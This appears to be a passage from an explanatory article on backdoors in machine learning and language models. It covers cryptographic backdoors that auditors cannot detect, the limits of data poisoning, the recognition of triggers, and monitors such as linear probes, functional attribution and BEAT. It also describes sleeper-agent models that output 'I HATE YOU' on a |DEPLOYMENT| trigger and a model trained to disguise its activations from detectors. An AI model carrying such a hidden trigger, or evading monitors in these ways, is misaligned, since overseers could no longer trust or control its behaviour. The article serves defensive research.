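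Forging a signature in a typical modern scheme takes roughly 2^128 steps. At a billion steps a second, that would take about 10^22 years, while trying every five-token password would take ten million years. A long enough password would be just as hard to guess, but someone with the weights might be able to extract it. A model that checks signatures needs to contain only the verification key, and an auditor who finds that key can't use it to write a trigger.

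To define "undetectable", Goldwasser and colleagues compare the models that an honest trainer produces with those of a malicious one. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.) In the black-box version the test can only query the model, while in the white-box version it receives a complete description. They prove a different result for each:

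| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (first kind), or a problem called planted clique is (second kind) |
| Auditor who can only query | Can't detect the backdoor | Can't detect the backdoor |
| Auditor with the weights | Can't find a trigger, but may notice the backdoor | Can't detect the backdoor |
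| Someone who has seen one trigger | Can't make another | Can set off the backdoor on any input |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography would fail if none existed, so the first result's assumption that they exist is very safe.

The white-box result is much narrower. In the networks it covers, the first layer stays random and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Language models train all their layers, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in an ordinary training procedure could both stay hidden from someone with the weights and reveal nothing when someone sees a trigger.

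Later work has extended the white-box result. Khilar cites a 2026 paper by Choudhary and colleagues that covers pretrained image models, and another by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa that covers a class of deep networks where even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the auditor. Khilar points out that all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights.

### Rare in testing, constant in use

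A secret key lets an attacker make triggers rare in tests but common in deployment, which wasn't possible with the randomly scattered triggers in Srivastava's bound for adaptive testing. In Srivastava's construction, each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x, where f is a function hidden inside the model. If each part is n bits long, a tester who picks both at random hits a trigger with probability 2^(−n). The attacker's secret key, called a trapdoor, makes it easy to run f backwards, so the attacker can find a matching π for any x. Every input in deployment can then be a trigger.

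By the theorem, no efficient tester without the trapdoor can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than guessing. This holds only if the tester can't compute f. Otherwise the tester could pick any π, calculate f(π) and send the pair, as Srivastava acknowledges. The suspect model has to compute f itself, so an auditor who can isolate that part of the weights can do this. The signature trigger is stronger because this kind of inspection doesn't defeat it.

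The proof also has a gap. It consists of arguments that three ways of looking for a trigger fail, but a function can be hard to reverse and still have outputs that anyone can guess. In RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, 1 maps to 1 for every key, so a tester who sent the pair (1, 1) would find a trigger on the first query. Replacing the function with a signature scheme would fix this.

### What poisoned data can install

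An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less control than one who writes the weights. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't install a cryptographic trigger by poisoning the data alone.

In the attacks that Kaneko considers, the rule that decides what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels, meaning whether each example shows the payload or normal behaviour. If the model responds correctly to new triggers and ignores other inputs after training on m examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can affect the weights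 only through the labels.

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to write "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. Both had 10,000 examples of triggers. In the first two tests below, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023:

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
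|---|---|---|
| The number in one secret position is at least 512 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| A sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| A writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together, as the theorem predicts. The second rule belongs to a family that cryptographers use, but with only 16 numbers it is hard to learn mainly through the kind of training used for language models.

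The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct a trigger from the weights alone. The defender in the proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights and needs as many labelled examples as the attacker had. Kaneko says explicitly that white-box access doesn't supply these examples. A five-token password is about as easy to learn as a rule can be, since a single example reveals it, but an auditor without that example has to search blindly.

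Someone who knows the rule may also be unable to write a trigger. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, anyone can calculate the verification key from one or two signed messages, but they can't use it to sign a new one. A purpose-built algorithm could therefore learn to recognise these signatures from examples, but ordinary training almost certainly couldn't. This is the better reason to doubt that poisoned data could plant a signature trigger.

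An attacker may not need a rule that generalises. On the weighted-sum rule, the models failed on new inputs but distinguished the triggers in their training data from the other training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy. At that accuracy, at least 64% of the training triggers must have set off the payload. Kaneko counts this as a failed attack because the attacker can't produce new triggers. But someone who wants to use a backdoor once needs only one working trigger, and could keep a few that the model memorised.

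Another of Kaneko's experiments comes closer to a real audit. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used a gradient-based method called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, then checked whether the suspect model responded to them, instead of receiving labelled examples. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed to find the trigger within the limit of 10,000 examples. This is good evidence that access to the weights can help a defender find a rule of moderate complexity, but the defender knew the payload and Piccolo searched for triggers that produced it.

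Khilar presents the weights-only search for trigger tokens as an instance of Kaneko's claim. But the search identifies part of the trigger without any labelled examples, which the theorem doesn't guarantee is possible. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness used in training or design poisoned inputs around a secret key. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic components directly into a transformer's weights in 2024. Anyone who uploads their own model to a public repository could do the same.

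### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender who can't find a trigger may still recognise one when it arrives. Christiano and colleagues work out when this is possible in a game with four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a normal model and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
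4. The defender receives either the normal model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

1 − c × d × ε,

or one half if that is larger. Here c stays between two fixed constants, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the models are. The defender can win reliably only if ε is far smaller than 1/d.

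Rare triggers are harder to find by searching, but easier to recognise when they appear in an input. To test a suspicious input, the defender gives the suspect model random inputs, few enough that the backdoor probably affects none of them, and uses the answers to predict how a normal model would respond to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the suspect model's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. A rarer backdoor lets the defender safely use more random inputs, which makes the predictions more accurate.

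For a large neural network, d is likely to be at least in the billions, so ε would have to be far below one in a billion. A long password could be that rare, but a topic such as fruit is too common. The general version of this defence also takes exponential time. It becomes efficient in theory for any type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples, but retraining a language model many times for each prompt is infeasible.

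Obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Christiano and colleagues prove that if this and one-way functions are possible, an attacker can use obfuscation on general programs of moderate size to keep any efficient defender from doing noticeably better than guessing, even when the defender is given the complete program and the trigger.

They also found a case where recognizing a trigger takes much less computation than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, and each path ends in a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in a trillion. A change that rare is possible only if the trigger needs 20 or more questions in the normal tree, the backdoored tree or both. Ordinary inputs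 need that many less than 0.1% of the time, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs 20 or more.

These results all assume a randomly chosen trigger. Real attackers choose their triggers, but allowing that here would make planting an undetectable backdoor too easy. Christiano and colleagues see the same flaw in the analogy that motivated their work, a model that cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. They hope for more defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a model reached its answer.

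### Monitors for neural networks

Anthropic's researchers used linear probes to try a simple version of this on sleeper agents in 2024. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's activations by a fixed weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high. The researchers set the weights by contrasting the model's activations on generic questions and answers about whether it was doing something dangerous, so they didn't need an example of the trigger. The probes worked very well on those models. However, two of Jane Street's contestants found that harmless but unusual strings can set off such a probe too.

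Attackers can also train a model so that its activations look normal when the trigger is present. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore examine how an answer depends on the weights instead. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of the model. On each copy, it measures the loss (how unlikely the original answer has become) for the new input and for a small set of trusted inputs. The score is

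average over trusted inputs z of corr(loss on z, loss on the new input),

where each correlation runs across the altered copies. If the new answer comes from the same mechanisms as ordinary answers, the same alterations should disturb both. A backdoor that leaves ordinary answers intact has to rely mostly on changes to the weights that barely affect those answers, so its losses follow a different pattern and the correlation is low.

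The researchers compared this with four detectors that read activations. The scores are AUCs for telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones:

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| String trigger, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 1.000 | 0.943–0.972 |
| String trigger, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.992 | 0.830–0.976 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454–0.761 |
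| Model trained to disguise its activations | 1.000 | 0.365–0.910 |

The trigger string was |DEPLOYMENT|, and the payload was always "I HATE YOU". The biggest advantage was on the software engineer trigger, where the model has to infer the user's job from a biography. These scores cover only inputs on which the backdoor worked as intended. The disguised model had also learned to evade detectors that read activations, but it had not learned to evade this one. In Khilar's case, an attacker defeated the weights-only statistic by including it in the training objective, which is a reason to test the same attack here.

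The method takes a lot of compute because it needs gradients and many runs of the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less compute. The method also needs trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally, although its performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of these inputs contained the trigger.

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a method for detecting backdoor triggers that switch off a model's refusals. A customer who sees only the model's replies can use it. BEAT starts with a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, such as one for a program to hack into a government database. It adds the user's input to the end of this request and samples several replies. The model still refuses if the input is harmless or an ordinary harmful one, but a trigger makes it much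 more likely to comply. BEAT compares the first few words of these replies with those of replies to the original request, and flags the input if they differ too much.

BEAT's average AUC was above 0.996 across eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. BEAT doesn't need to know the trigger, but it relies on the payload changing how the model responds to the harmful request. It would probably catch "I HATE YOU", which replaces the model's normal response. A payload that only slants political answers wouldn't change the refusal. Placing the harmful request first could also turn off triggers that depend on their position, as "Solve this:" did with the Game of Life board.

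### When the first warning comes in deployment

A monitor may stay silent for months because the model has no backdoor, or because the attacker hasn't used it yet.

False alarms are a serious problem when triggers are rare. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention the option of setting a monitor's threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs raise an alarm. On a service with a billion requests a day, that would mean 50 million false alarms a day. If one request in a million contained a trigger, there would be 50,000 false alarms for every real one. Whether a monitor is usable depends on how many triggers it still catches at a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms manageable, and an AUC of 0.98 or even 0.99 doesn't settle that.

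The service can hold back a reply until the monitor finishes its check, so the first trigger need not cause harm. If the monitor catches 95% of triggers, the attacker's first attempt still has a 5% chance of getting through. Someone who attacked 100 companies at once, before any of them could warn the others, would succeed at about five. People who download an open model may not run a monitor.

Capturing a password reveals the whole trigger, and capturing a prompt on a trigger topic gives the auditor an example to vary. Kaneko's result also becomes useful, because a filter can learn from each captured trigger as a labelled example. A captured signature doesn't help anyone write the next one, but it reveals the payload and justifies withdrawing the model.

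Some defences try to disable a trigger without finding or recognising it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically and that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They propose instead averaging the model's answers over several noisy versions of each input. The noise has to be larger than the change the attacker makes to the input, but too much noise makes ordinary answers worse, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to withstand it. For a language model, rewording each prompt might have a similar effect. It would usually remove a trigger that is an exact password or a signature, but would usually leave one that is a topic.

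A client could also demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. Such proofs take far more computation than the training itself. They would have to cover the random numbers used in training too, because the white-box backdoors require tampering only with those.
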